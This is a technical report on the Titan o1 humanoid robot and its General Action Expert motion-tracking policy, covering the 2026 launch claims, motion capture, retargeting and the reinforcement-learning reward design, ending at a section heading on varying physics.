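# Titan o1: a humanoid robot that copies a person's movements in real time

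## The March 2026 demonstration and the background to it

Titan o1, a humanoid robot from Westlake Robotics in Hangzhou, China, copies a person's movements in real time. The operator wears a motion-capture suit that records the positions and angles of their body parts many times a second, and the robot waves, squats or kicks along with them while keeping its balance. Roboticists use the word teleoperation for any control of a robot by a person, whether through a joystick, a headset or, as here, the operator's own body.

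The software behind the copying is the General Action Expert (GAE), a large neural network that turns the operator's movement and the robot's sensor readings into commands for the robot's joints. Westlake Robotics, which began at Westlake University in Hangzhou, launched Titan o1 on 23 March 2026 with a demonstration and a long list of claims. *GAE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the company and the university, followed in September with a detailed technical account.

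### What the company showed

Titan o1 appeared publicly some weeks before its launch. On 13 February the Hangzhou government's English-language website posted a promotional clip, EHangzhou's *Titan o1*, with a caption about an "upgraded GAE model" that combined skilled hand work with whole-body movement. "Upgraded" implies that the company had an earlier version. The caption also included a promise to bring "the 'far away' right to your fingertips", so operating the robot from a distance was part of the pitch from the start.

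The formal launch came on Monday 23 March. Xinhua, the state news agency, covered it the next day in *Chinese company unveils humanoid robot powered by general action foundation model* (2026). In Hangzhou, an operator in a motion-capture suit waved, turned and kicked a ball, and Titan o1 did the same. Xinhua's reporter noted that the robot matched the operator's arm swing, torso rotation, step length and kick height. CnTechPost's *Chinese team releases humanoid robot capable of replicating human movements in real time* draws on the company's statement and adds squats, more turns and "self-adjustments after losing balance", but does not mention what made the robot lose its balance or how often it failed to recover.

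The kick is the most informative of these movements. As Wang and colleagues point out, in many teleoperation systems the operator's commands move only the arms or torso, and a separate program handles walking. A robot built that way can wave and walk, but it cannot copy a kick because its legs do not follow the operator's. Titan o1 had to copy the person's leg movement while standing on one foot. This is good evidence of whole-body control but weak evidence of reliability, since the reports do not say how many times the robot tried the kick or fell.

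### One robot, two names

English launch coverage uses the name Titan o1. According to CnTechPost, "Titan" comes from the giants of Greek mythology and the "o" stands for omnipotence. Chinese articles from August and September use a different name, 西湖o1, or Westlake o1, and Wang and colleagues write "Westlake O1" in their paper. 西湖 means "West Lake" and is also the first part of the company's Chinese name.

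Westlake o1 and Titan o1 are almost certainly the same machine. 钟 (2026), in *西湖大学系大小脑公司，融了数亿*, reports that Westlake Robotics formally launched Westlake o1 at the beginning of the year, which fits the launch of Titan o1 and no other known event. Both names include "o1" and are linked to the same maker and motion model. The match is inferred from these details rather than from an announced change of name. This report calls the robot Titan o1 from here on.

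### The launch claims and where they came from

An English-language search finds many articles about Titan o1 but very few independent accounts. EHangzhou's *Chinese company unveils humanoid robot powered by general action foundation model* uses Xinhua's headline and text. El.kz, in Kazakhstan, ran the same text and credited Xinhua. *Chinese firm unveils humanoid robot powered by advanced action model*, from the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, is a light rewording. Westlake University's *In the Media* page also lists the Xinhua headline, and visitors might take this for outside recognition if they don't know that the company grew out of the university.

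The remaining coverage is based on information from the company or the university. CnTechPost used the company's statement, and TechNode cited Westlake University as saying that Titan o1 was no longer a laboratory prototype but a product that could be customised. A claim repeated by many outlets may therefore have a single source. The table lists the main claims.

| Claim at the launch | Who reported it | What supported it in March 2026 |
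|---|---|---|
| The robot responds "in milliseconds" | Xinhua, CnTechPost | Close following in the demonstration, but no measured delay |
| It needs no programming for each movement | CnTechPost | The demonstration, in part |
| It keeps up with any operator | EHangzhou, from the founder | Statement only |
| One person can control several robots, or "dozens" | Xinhua ("multiple"), CnTechPost ("dozens") | Statement only |
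| The operator can be somewhere else | CnTechPost, TechNode | Statement only |
| GAE also works on robots of other structures and sizes | EHangzhou | Statement only |
| The algorithm is at least six months ahead of foreign teams | CnTechPost | Statement only |

The phrase "in milliseconds" is imprecise. It could describe a delay of 20 milliseconds, which an operator would hardly notice, or one of 500, which an operator would find very frustrating. Without a figure and an explanation of how it was measured, the claim means only that the robot appeared to respond quickly.

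The claim about programming is better founded. Wang Donglin, the company's founder, told reporters that the movements were "real-time responses to the operator's spontaneous actions", and if so, nobody had scripted them. But EHangzhou also says GAE carries out the right action whether or not anyone has performed it before. Waving, turning and kicking cannot test that, because they are among the most common human movements and any large collection of motion data would contain them. A system that needs no programming can still need training, and Wang and colleagues trained the model described in their paper on more than 10,000 hours of motion data.

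According to Xinhua, several robots controlled together "perform the same tasks simultaneously". This means that they all copy one person's movements in unison, rather than each doing a different job. The reports of the demonstration describe a single robot.

The six-month lead is the hardest claim to assess, because the company named no rival team and no measure on which it was ahead. CnTechPost's *Westlake Robotics secures Pre-A+ funding to advance embodied AI*, an article about a later investment, repeated the claim without naming either. CNMRA's *XGSynBot launched the wheeled humanoid robot XG Z1*, a round-up of robot news, went further and presented GAE as a world first, as did 钟 in September. Checking these claims would require a test in which GAE and a competitor attempt the same movements, and the launch did not include one.

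### The company and its founders

Westlake Robotics came out of the Machine Intelligence Laboratory (MiLAB) at Westlake University. Wang Donglin directs the laboratory and is deputy head of the university's artificial intelligence department. *一个月内再融数亿，杭州这家“不造机器人身体”的公司，资本抢着买单* (郑, 2026) describes his field as deep reinforcement learning and robot behaviour, and mentions among the team's earlier projects a robotic guide dog that appeared on national television. He is also a corresponding author of the GAE paper, whose first author is Yuefan Wang. The co-founder, Zhang Yue, comes from natural language processing and is vice-dean of the university's school of engineering. According to 郑, Wang Donglin is responsible for action and Zhang Yue for language.

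The sources disagree about when the company began. CnTechPost gives 2021, and 钟 specifies June of that year. But *杭州具身智能通用大脑公司，半年融了5亿元* (2026), published by 智东西, the Chinese technology outlet that also published 钟's article, says the business started in 2024. Neither 智东西 article explains the difference. Most likely, the founders set up the company in 2021 and began commercial work three years later, which is fairly common for firms that grow out of university laboratories.

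The sources also differ on what the company makes. 郑's headline describes it as a firm that "doesn't build robot bodies", while 智东西 and 钟 both list a humanoid body of its own among its three lines of development. The headline seems to reflect a difference in emphasis. According to 郑, Westlake Robotics has staked its future on software because it believes humanoid hardware is becoming much the same across makers.

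The company describes that software with an analogy to the human brain. Its "general brain" is meant to understand the surroundings, break a task into steps and plan. GAE is the "general cerebellum", named after the part of the brain that coordinates movement and maintains balance. The analogy is useful in one respect, because GAE works out how to move but does not choose what to do. At the launch, a person in a suit made that choice. TechNode lists proposed uses from education, retail and performance to policing, firefighting and mining, and CnTechPost reports that the original motive was to send robots into dangerous work in place of people.

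### Why a robot cannot replay a person's joint angles

A suit can record the angle of every joint in a person's body, but a two-legged robot that simply sets its own joints to the same angles will usually fall. Something close to this method does work for a robot arm bolted to a workbench.

According to Wang and colleagues, human motion cannot serve directly as a target for a humanoid because the robot's body does not match a person's. One difference is in the joints. A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a robot can move, and in most humanoids each one corresponds to a motorised joint. An elbow that only bends and straightens has one. A human shoulder has three, because it can swing forward, lift sideways and rotate, and a robot needs three separate hinges to imitate it. The robot's limbs also have different lengths, its joints stop at different angles, and its weight is distributed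 differently.

Even a robot built exactly like the operator would have trouble copying their movements. Besides its joints, a walking robot has six degrees of freedom that no motor drives. Its whole body can shift forward, sideways or up, and it can pitch, roll or turn. Bolting an arm to a workbench fixes all six, but a walking robot can influence them only by pushing on the ground with its feet. Joint angles describe the shape of the body but not whether it is upright or toppling over.

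Consider the kick. A person who lifts one leg shifts their weight over the other foot without thinking about it, by an amount that suits their own body. A robot with heavier thighs that takes up exactly the same pose will have its weight a little to one side of where it should be. Small errors of this kind do not stay small. A standard simplification treats the robot as a weight on top of a stick. If the weight is at height *h*, and at a horizontal distance *d* from the point under the foot where the ground pushes back, it accelerates sideways at

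(*g* / *h*) × *d*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The further the weight leans, the faster it moves away. With the weight 0.7 metres above the ground, an error of one centimetre grows to about 21 centimetres within a second if nothing corrects it, and by then the robot has to take a step or fall.

The motors add a complication of their own. In GAE's case, as in many walking robots, a command to a joint is a target angle, and a simple low-level controller turns it into a turning force, or torque:

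torque = *k*<sub>p</sub> × (target angle − actual angle) − *k*<sub>d</sub> × speed of the joint

The constants *k*<sub>p</sub> and *k*<sub>d</sub> set how stiffly the joint pulls towards its target and how strongly it resists fast motion. When the joint is still and exactly on target, the torque is zero. A knee that carries the robot's weight needs torque all the time, so it sags slightly away from its target. To match the angle of the operator's knee, the controller must set a slightly different target angle, and the size of the difference depends on the load at that moment.

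So it is better to treat the human pose as a target that the robot may not fully reach. Many times a second, a controller has to compare that pose with the robot's actual state and choose commands that bring the robot as close to it as possible without losing balance.

### How a policy learns to do this

A policy is a trained network that converts sensor readings and a target movement into joint commands. It learns to do this in training, without hand-written rules such as "lean left when the right foot lifts". GAE's policy runs 50 times a second. Each time, it receives a description of the human movement and the robot's own state, which includes the angles and speeds of the joints, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the previous command. It then returns one target angle for each motorised joint.

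The policy acquires this behaviour through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Engineers build a simulated robot that obeys the laws of physics and let the policy control it. At each step a formula pays out a reward, higher when the simulated body is close to the target movement and lower when, for instance, the motors strain near their limits. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. It aims to raise the total

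*r*<sub>1</sub> + *γr*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>3</sub> + …

in which *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the rewards at successive steps and *γ* is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. Wang and colleagues set it at 0.97. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second ahead then counts for about a fifth of an immediate one. This is how balance enters the calculation. A pose that matches the operator perfectly now but leads to a fall half a second later forfeits the rewards that would have followed, and the policy learns to give up a little accuracy to stay on its feet.

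Simulation makes the method practical. Early in training, the robot falls constantly, and a real humanoid would not survive many of those falls. A computer can run large numbers of simulated robots at once and reset each one after a fall without damage. However, no simulation is exact. Real floors are more or less slippery than the simulated one, and real motors respond late. A policy that has learned the quirks of its simulator may fail on hardware, so engineers vary friction, weights and delays during training, hoping that the range will cover the real robot's conditions.

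### From one controller per routine to one for everything

Robots had been dancing with the help of reinforcement learning for some time before 2026, but often with a separate policy for each routine. Developers train such a policy by rewarding a simulated robot for matching one recorded dance. The result can be impressive, but the policy works only for that dance, so each new routine requires more training. 智东西 lists rigid, pre-set action scripts among the industry weaknesses that Westlake Robotics set out to address.

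GAE belongs to a family of models that replace the collection of specialists with one general motion tracker, a policy trained on so many different movements that it can follow new ones without further training. On 6 March, less than three weeks before the Titan o1 launch, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence unveiled a similar system, OmniXtreme, which uses a single algorithm to perform dozens of extreme movements, including backflips and martial-arts kicks. According to the Beijing Municipal Government (2026), the researchers first train a specialist policy for each kind of movement, then combine what these policies have learned in one controller and refine it to suit the behaviour of real motors.

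A specialist policy has an advantage on difficult movements such as a backflip, because all of its training can go toward the hard parts of one routine. A general tracker has to split its training among thousands of movements, most of them ordinary. The launch reports don't describe Titan o1 doing anything as hard as a backflip in March.

A specialist cannot follow a live operator, as much because of timing as because of the variety of movements. A recorded dance is complete before the robot starts, so the controller can use data from later in the recording to bend the robot's knees in time for a jump. When the operator is a person in a motion-capture suit, the controller can't detect a kick until the person's foot has left the ground and the suit's measurements have arrived.

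## Capturing the operator's movements and fitting them to the robot

Optical, inertial and VR-based systems can record the operator's movements, but with different errors. Retargeting then converts the human pose into one that a robot with different proportions and joints can take.

### Optical, inertial and VR capture

Optical systems use cameras around a room to locate markers on the operator's body. They measure position directly, so errors don't build up over time. *IMU- and Vision-Based Measurement Techniques for Joint Kinematics* (Ceriola, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) describes optical capture as the laboratory standard for checking other methods. A misplaced marker still shifts every angle calculated from it, and when an arm hides a marker from the cameras, software has to estimate its position. *ExtremControl* (Xiong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) controls a humanoid with an optical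 system that sends data 120 times a second. *HuMiT* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses VR equipment instead, arguing that optical suits are expensive, need a lot of calibration and confine the operator to a limited space.

An inertial suit tracks movement with sensors strapped to the body, so it needs no cameras. Each sensor contains a gyroscope, which measures how fast it is turning, and an accelerometer, which measures gravity and acceleration together. Many also have a magnetometer, which works as a compass. Software adds up the gyroscope readings to get an orientation, but their small errors add up too, so the result drifts. Gravity can correct the tilt but not the heading. The compass can correct the heading, but Ceriola and colleagues note that nearby metal or electronics can throw it off by more than 30 degrees.

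Position is harder to track because no sensor in the suit measures it. Software can subtract gravity from the accelerometer reading and integrate the remainder twice, but a tilt error of one degree leaves about 0.17 metres per second squared of gravity in the result. That alone produces a position error of about two metres after five seconds. Commercial systems limit such errors by modelling the body as linked segments. *Wearable IMU-Derived Kinematic Reference Profiles of Lower-Limb Kick and Wipe Gestures*, a study of the foot movements that open a car's tailgate, used one of these systems, the Xsens Awinda, with seven sensors on the lower body recording 100 times a second.

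Ceriola and colleagues report that carefully calibrated inertial systems commonly measure the forward and backward angles of the leg joints to within 3 to 6 degrees. That range applies to healthy adults walking on level ground, and a kick is harder to measure. For a 93-centimetre leg, a 5-degree error at the hip misplaces the foot by about 8 centimetres. Ceriola and colleagues also cite a comparison of ten orientation algorithms that found errors of 3.8 to 7.1 degrees at the best settings. The algorithms' developers had typically reported errors of about 1 degree.

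VR capture tracks only a few points on the body and estimates the rest. Xiong and colleagues combined a headset and hand controllers with trackers on the waist and both feet, and received data 60 times a second. Nothing tracked the torso, so they estimated its lean from the headset's position relative to the pelvis. An operator who cranes their neck forward will therefore seem to lean a little. Cao and colleagues used a headset, two controllers and two lower-leg trackers. The headset's software used these to infer 24 body points about 80 times a second. The operator could put everything on in less than a minute.

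All these systems send data more often than GAE's policy runs, which is 50 times a second. Wang and colleagues used both motion capture and a VR set-up that tracks the head, hands and feet, but they do not name the motion-capture equipment or say whether it was optical or inertial. The launch coverage mentions a "suit", but operators wear suits for both types. Data from both set-ups reaches GAE in the format of SMPL, a standard digital model of the human body with adjustable shape and pose.

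### The gloves

SMPL describes the body but not individual fingers, so Titan o1's operator wore gloves supplied by MANUS. In its promotional account of the project, *How Westlake Robotics' GAE Embodiment AI System Achieves Full-Body Teleoperation* (2026), MANUS claims that the gloves output 25 degrees of freedom, follow every finger "regardless of hand pose or object interaction" and stay accurate through long sessions without recalibration. MANUS gives no error figures.

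The gloves address a real problem. Ceriola and colleagues report that cameras struggle to follow fingers when a hand closes around an object, and that inertial sensors are cumbersome on parts this small. MANUS also says the gloves make GAE's "motion inference" more accurate, but the September paper offers little support for that. Wang and colleagues' tracking reward lists body parts from the pelvis to the wrists, but no fingers. The finger data more likely goes to a separate controller in the robot's hand, while GAE moves the arm.

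### Retargeting as a minimisation

General Motion Retargeting (GMR), a method from Stanford University, shows how the conversion usually works. The method, described in *Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025), first pairs parts of the human body with parts of the robot, such as torso with torso and left foot with left foot. It then rotates the coordinate axes so that the human and robot neutral poses match, and scales the human positions to the robot's size.

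Next, a solver looks for the robot pose *q* that comes closest to the scaled human pose. It minimises

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [ *a*<sub>*k*</sub> ‖*R*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>human</sup> ⊖ *R*<sub>*k*</sub>(*q*)‖<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sub>*k*</sub> ‖*p*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>target</sup> − *p*<sub>*k*</sub>(*q*)‖<sup>2</sup> ]

subject to *q*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *q* ≤ *q*<sub>max</sub>

The symbols have these meanings:

- *q* is the list of numbers that fixes the robot's pose: the position and orientation of its pelvis, and the angle of every joint.
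- *k* runs over the paired body parts, and Σ<sub>*k*</sub> adds up their errors.
- *R*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>human</sup> is the orientation of the human part, and *R*<sub>*k*</sub>(*q*) is the orientation of the matching robot part in pose *q*.
- ⊖ gives the rotation that separates two orientations.
- *p*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>target</sup> is the scaled human position, and *p*<sub>*k*</sub>(*q*) is the position of the robot part.
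- ‖ ‖<sup>2</sup> is the squared size of an error, so one large error costs more than several small ones.
- *a*<sub>*k*</sub> and *b*<sub>*k*</sub> are weights that set how much each orientation and position matters.
- *q*<sub>min</sub> and *q*<sub>max</sub> are the limits of the joints.

When the robot cannot reach the human pose, the weights determine which parts of the pose it matches most closely. For example, a heavy weight on hand position puts the hand in the right place but leaves the elbow at an odd angle. Araújo and colleagues solve the problem in two passes. The first uses all the orientations but only the positions of the hands and feet, and the second adds the remaining positions. They start each frame from the previous frame's solution, which usually keeps the joints from jumping.

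The formula doesn't include the floor, gravity or the robot's weight, so the best answer may put a foot below ground or describe a pose in which the robot would fall over. After converting a whole recording, Araújo and colleagues find the lowest point any body part reaches and shift the entire motion so that this point is on the floor. A live system can't do that, because the motion may not have reached its lowest point yet. Xiong and colleagues instead have the operator stand in a neutral pose at the start and use it to set a fixed offset for each foot.

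### A step and a leg lift

EHangzhou reported that the robot's step length and leg lift matched the operator's in rhythm at the launch. The distances almost certainly differed, since the robot is much shorter than most adults. Humanoid.Guide's catalogue entry, misspelt *Totan O1*, gives its height as 134 centimetres but is labelled "Not verified".

Suppose an operator who is 175 centimetres tall, with hips 93 centimetres above the floor, takes a 70-centimetre step and then raises a straight leg until the foot is 40 centimetres up. The catalogue gives no leg length for the robot, so its hip height here is assumed to be 67 centimetres. The simplest conversion multiplies every distance by the ratio of the robot's height to the operator's, 134/175 or 0.766. Another uses the ratio of their hip heights, 67/93 or 0.720.

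| | Operator | Robot, scaled by height | Robot, scaled by hip height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip height when standing | 93 cm | 71 cm | 67 cm |
| Step length | 70 cm | 54 cm | 50 cm |
| Height of the raised foot | 40 cm | 31 cm | 29 cm |
| Angle of the raised leg from vertical | 55° | 57° | 55° |

Scaling by height gives a recognisable step and a nearly correct leg lift, but it places the hips 4 centimetres higher than the robot's legs can support, so either the feet hover or the solver has to lower the hips. Scaling by hip height works better for the legs because it preserves the angle of the lift and keeps the standing foot on the floor. It may be wrong for the arms, so Xiong and colleagues scale the feet by pelvis height and the hands by arm length.

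The robot's feet slide if the software scales the hips' travel and the legs by different ratios. As the operator steps, their hips travel about 70 centimetres forward over the planted foot. If the software scales that travel by 0.766 but the leg by 0.720, the robot's planted foot slips forward by 70 × (0.766 − 0.720), or about 3 centimetres, on every step. Araújo and colleagues found that they had to scale the pelvis's movement through the room by one uniform factor to avoid sliding.

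Some problems remain even when the proportions match perfectly. If the robot's hip joint stops at 50 degrees, it can't make the 55-degree lift at any scale. A robot whose centre of mass is 72 per cent as high as the operator's also topples about 18 per cent faster, so a pause on one leg that is comfortable for the operator is harder for the robot to hold. Objects don't shrink with the robot either, so when the operator reaches to the height of a one-metre table, the robot's hand reaches only about 72 centimetres and hits the side.

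Cao and colleagues had their robot try to catch a thrown ball, and it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. They attribute the failures to the difference between the operator's reach and the robot's, not to delay.

### What retargeting errors do to a controller

To isolate the effect of retargeting, Araújo and colleagues converted 21 recorded motions, from walking to kung fu, for the Unitree G1, a humanoid 132 centimetres tall. They used three open-source methods, GMR, PHC and ProtoMotions, and also included a ready-made conversion from Unitree, the robot's maker. They then trained a separate policy on each converted motion, using the same training method, and counted how often the simulated robot finished without falling or straying too far from its target.

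For 14 of the 21 motions, every method succeeded in more than 98 per cent of attempts in the simulator used for training, so the choice of method hardly mattered. The table shows the largest differences in a second simulator, set up to resemble real deployment, with 100 attempts per policy. The last row gives the average position error across all the motions in the training simulator.

| | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Unitree |
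|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance 1, success | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dance 2, success | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop-and-go run, success | 74% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Dance 5, success | 100% | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| Average position error | 248 mm | 140 mm | 104 mm | 77 mm |

Araújo and colleagues traced these failures to visible faults in the converted motions. PHC sank the robot into the ground during the two failed dances, by 60 centimetres in one case. ProtoMotions passed one leg through the other in the run, and GMR made the waist jump suddenly in a ten-second stretch of Dance 5. A policy can often work around an impossible target, but it loses accuracy, and sometimes it never learns the motion.

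The results warrant some caution because GMR is the team's own method. It could read the recordings directly, while PHC and ProtoMotions needed an extra conversion to SMPL-type bodies that may have added errors. The tests also used only one robot and one collection of motions, and were not run on physical hardware. However, GMR's poor result in Dance 5 makes the general finding more convincing, since the same kind of damage appears in the team's own method.

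### A learned alternative

A neural network can learn the conversion, which avoids solving a new minimisation for every frame. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one on 2,200 pairs of human and robot motions in *A Scalable Whole-body Motion Transfer via Implicit Kinodynamic Motion Retargeting*. "Kinodynamic" means that the method accounts for forces as well as geometry. To include forces, the team had policies follow the network's output in a physics simulator, collected 440 movements that the simulated robot could perform, and used them to refine the network.

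The network converts about 5,000 frames a second, compared with 64 for GMR and 21 for PHC. At those speeds, converting 10,000 hours of motion recorded at 30 frames a second, about the size of GAE's training set, would take GMR 195 days and the network two and a half days. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the human recordings, the network's output also stayed smooth, while the frame-by-frame methods passed the shaking on to the robot.

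The physics stage made less difference. It reduced average joint acceleration from 30.2 to 29.2 radians per second squared, about 3 per cent, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) by about 5 per cent. The network also works on blocks of fixed length, which can leave small jumps between blocks. Working in blocks suits preparing training data better than following a live operator, because the system would have to wait for each block to fill.

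### How GAE does it, and what gets lost

Wang and colleagues do their explicit retargeting during training. They reshape the SMPL body to the robot's proportions but keep its human-style ball joints, then fit the recorded motions to this intermediate body. A simulated robot with the real robot's hinges learns to follow the fitted motions, and its movements become the targets for the policy that will run on the hardware. That policy receives the raw human motion as input, so in effect it learns the scaling and joint limits itself. Live operation therefore needs no solver, which would add delay.

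Skipping the solver may also improve accuracy. Xiong and colleagues found that GMR's solver placed the hands an average of 72 millimetres from their scaled targets, and the feet 24 millimetres. They also leave the solver out of live control, as do Cao and colleagues, but both teams still scale the operator's measurements with simple formulas after a short calibration. GAE's approach makes the conversion harder to inspect because it produces no separate robot pose for an engineer to check. Wang and colleagues also report no comparison of operators of different heights, so the founder's claim that the robot can keep up with any operator remains untested.

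GAE's description of the operator consists of positions, velocities and rotations, but not forces, so a person leaning on a table produces the same data as a person holding the same pose without one. The description also omits contact between the feet and the floor, which Xiong and colleagues have to estimate in their own system from each foot's height and speed.

The robot can still push on things, but the operator controls the force only indirectly. Its motors pull harder the further a joint is from its target angle, so an operator who wants more force has to move their hand past the point where the robot's hand has stopped. Without force feedback, they must judge the distance by eye.

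Grip has the same problem. MANUS gloves record finger movements but not how hard the fingers squeeze, and one of the robot hands in the GAE experiments has only three fingers to copy the operator's five. In Cao and colleagues' trials, which did not use these gloves, the robot carried a water jug in 9 of 10 attempts, and the main fault was the jug tipping out of its grasp. It hung up a coat in only 6 of 10 attempts because the operator could not control which way the hanger pointed.

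## How the General Action Expert keeps the robot balanced while it copies

The operator's suit provides data on the operator's movements but no instructions for keeping the robot upright, so GAE must compute joint commands that follow those movements as closely as balance allows.

### What the policy receives

GAE receives only the operator's movement, readings from the robot's body, and its own previous command. Wang and colleagues give it no camera or laser data, so it has no information about stairs, furniture or people nearby.

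Their ablations, meaning tests that remove or change one component, cover the training data and method but not these inputs. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) tested inputs on their own tracker for the Unitree G1. Their policy normally receives a record of its last ten steps, covering a fifth of a second. Without that record, errors in the position and tilt of the robot's body rose by 38 to 50 per cent. A short sequence of readings can reveal that a foot has begun to slip or that a motor is responding late, which a single set can't. Doubling the record to 20 steps brought no consistent improvement. Removing the target joint speeds had a smaller effect, raising errors by 7 to 15 per cent depending on the measure.

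### The network and its size

In August 2026 Wang Donglin described GAE as a single Transformer with hundreds of millions of parameters. A Transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The paper confirms that the policy is built around a Transformer. "Single" accurately describes the network that runs on the robot, but training also uses a separate policy and a network that estimates future rewards.

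The paper's list of training settings doesn't include a parameter count, so Wang's figure can't be checked against it. If the figure is right, GAE is very large for this kind of work. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's network has well under a million parameters, based on the layer sizes they give, and it completed all 1,024 of their simulated test motions without a fall. Evidently, a robot doesn't need a huge network to stay upright through ordinary movements. A larger one might help with harder or more varied movements, but showing that would require a test that changes only the network's size.

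During training, Wang and colleagues attach two small extra networks to the Transformer. One predicts the coming target and the other predicts the robot's coming state. Training then reduces the sum

*L* = *L*<sub>PPO</sub> + *λ*<sub>t</sub>*L*<sub>target</sub> + *λ*<sub>s</sub>*L*<sub>state</sub>

*L*<sub>PPO</sub> comes from proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. *L*<sub>target</sub> and *L*<sub>state</sub> are the errors of the two predictions, and the constants *λ*<sub>t</sub> and *λ*<sub>s</sub> are their weights. To predict well, the Transformer must learn how human movements usually continue and how the robot's body responds to commands. Knowing both helps the robot balance, because a controller that reacts only to the present pose will often react too late.

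### From a target angle to a turning force

On the G1, the policy returns 29 target angles, one for each motorised joint. Each joint's controller then pulls the joint towards its target angle like a spring of stiffness *k*<sub>p</sub>, with damping to prevent overshoot.

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman set *k*<sub>p</sub> for the G1's knee at 99 newton metres per radian. If a bent knee needs 30 newton metres to hold the robot up, the target has to differ from the actual angle by 30/99, or about 0.3 radians (17 degrees).

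With soft joints, the target angle is mainly a way to command torque. Another tracker, *BeyondMimic* (2025), is designed on this basis and allows target angles beyond the joint's mechanical limits, though the joint never reaches those angles.

Stiffer joints sag less, but they turn every small error or bit of sensor noise into a strong push. When Amadio and Mingo Hoffman tried them, tracking improved on some measures and worsened on others. The highest torque on a real G1 during a crouch rose from 54.5 to 75.2 newton metres, and the ankles oscillated more.

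The joint controllers can also run faster than the policy. In *SENTINEL* (2025), a different system for the G1, they update the torque 200 times a second, while the policy issues 50 commands a second. Each target therefore stays the same for four updates, and the controllers keep adjusting the torque as the joints move.

### The motion data

GAE trains on movements from videos, animations and motion capture, which complement each other. Videos show a wide variety of movements, but software has to estimate the poses from flat images. Animators can draw any movement, including physically impossible ones.

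Wang and colleagues then multiply the data in three ways. Mirroring swaps left and right, so one right-footed kick also provides a left-footed one. Stitching finds two recordings that contain a similar pose and blends them over a short interval, for example to turn a walk into a run. Recomposition takes the upper body from one recording and the lower body from another. The paper's example combines the upper body of a person drinking with the lower body of a person walking.

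Recomposition gives the robot more to learn about balance than the other two do. The combined pose is easy to draw, but when the robot performs it, the raised arm shifts the robot's weight and the steps shake the arm. Neither original recording shows how to handle these effects, so the policy has to learn by trial and error.

### The generator and the executor

A separate policy, which Wang and colleagues call the generator, controls the simulated robot that turns human motions into achievable targets for GAE. The generator has "privileged" information, which is available in a simulator but which a real robot can't measure.

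The executor is the policy that learns from these targets and later runs on the real robot. It uses only information that a real robot has, and it trains in a simulator that varies the physics. Splitting the work between the generator and the executor separates the problem of impossible targets from that of varying physics. When a policy trains on raw human movements in varying physics, a badly placed foot might result from a slippery floor or from a target that put the foot underground, and training gives the policy no good way to distinguish the two causes. The generator makes the targets at least physically possible before the executor trains on them.

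By September 2026, *OmniTrack* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) had already described a two-stage method of the same kind. It was published in February, and Wang and colleagues do not cite it. Several OmniTrack researchers work at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which also built OmniXtreme. In live use, OmniTrack has a simulated robot perform the operator's movement first, and the real robot follows the simulated one, whereas GAE's executor takes the human movement directly.

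Li and colleagues also measured the faults that such a first stage removes. In about 10,000 recordings converted with GMR, the floor-penetration rate was 67.7 per cent and the floating rate was 3.3 per cent. Both rates fell to zero in the simulated robot's versions, but these differed from the original poses by an average of 16 millimetres.

### What the training rewards

The reward has four tracking terms and a set of penalties. In the table, a hat marks the target value, *b* is a body part, from the pelvis to the wrists, *w*<sub>*b*</sub> is its weight, *k* sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows, and *τ*<sub>*j*</sub> is the torque at joint *j*.

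| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Position | exp(−*k* Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *w*<sub>*b*</sub> ‖*p̂*<sub>*b*</sub> − *p*<sub>*b*</sub>‖) | Where each part is, relative to the body's root |
| Velocity | exp(−*k* Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *w*<sub>*b*</sub> ‖*D*(*v̂*<sub>*b*</sub> − *v*<sub>*b*</sub>)‖) | How fast and in which direction it moves; *D* doubles vertical errors |
| Angular velocity | exp(−*k* Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *w*<sub>*b*</sub> ‖*ω̂*<sub>*b*</sub> − *ω*<sub>*b*</sub>‖) | How fast it turns |
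| Rotation | exp(−*k* Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *w*<sub>*b*</sub> *θ*<sub>*b*</sub>) | The angle *θ*<sub>*b*</sub> between its actual and target orientations |
| Torque limit (penalty) | Σ<sub>*j*</sub> max(0, *τ*<sub>*j*</sub>/*τ*<sub>*j*,max</sub> − 0.75) | Torque above 75 per cent of joint *j*'s limit |
| Change of command (penalty) | ‖*a*<sub>*t*</sub> − *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>‖<sup>2</sup> | How abruptly the policy changes its commands |

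Training also penalizes joint angles and speeds beyond their limits, and torque, power, joint speed and joint acceleration in general. These penalties keep the policy from gaining a little accuracy by shaking or by overloading the motors.

Each tracking term pays 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the error grows, so the most the robot can earn in a step is 4. No term refers to balance, the centre of mass or contact between the feet and the floor. The incentive to stay upright comes instead from the later rewards that a fall would forfeit. At the discount factor of 0.97, perfect tracking forever is worth

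4 / (1 − 0.97) ≈ 133

A robot that matches the operator exactly but falls after half a second collects about 71, assuming it earns nothing on the ground, while one that gives up 10 per cent of its accuracy to stay standing collects 120.

The position term measures each body part's position relative to the root rather than to a fixed point in the room, so it doesn't penalize the policy if the whole robot drifts while keeping the right pose. The velocity term discourages drift, but it doesn't account for how far the robot has already drifted.

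Training uses a critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come, to judge which actions led to good results. GAE's critic adds up five estimates, one for each tracking term and one for all the penalties. Separate estimates make it easier to learn, for instance, that a movement will score well on position and badly on rotation. Wang and colleagues collect 16 steps, about a third of a second, from each simulated robot before updating the networks.

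### Varying the physics

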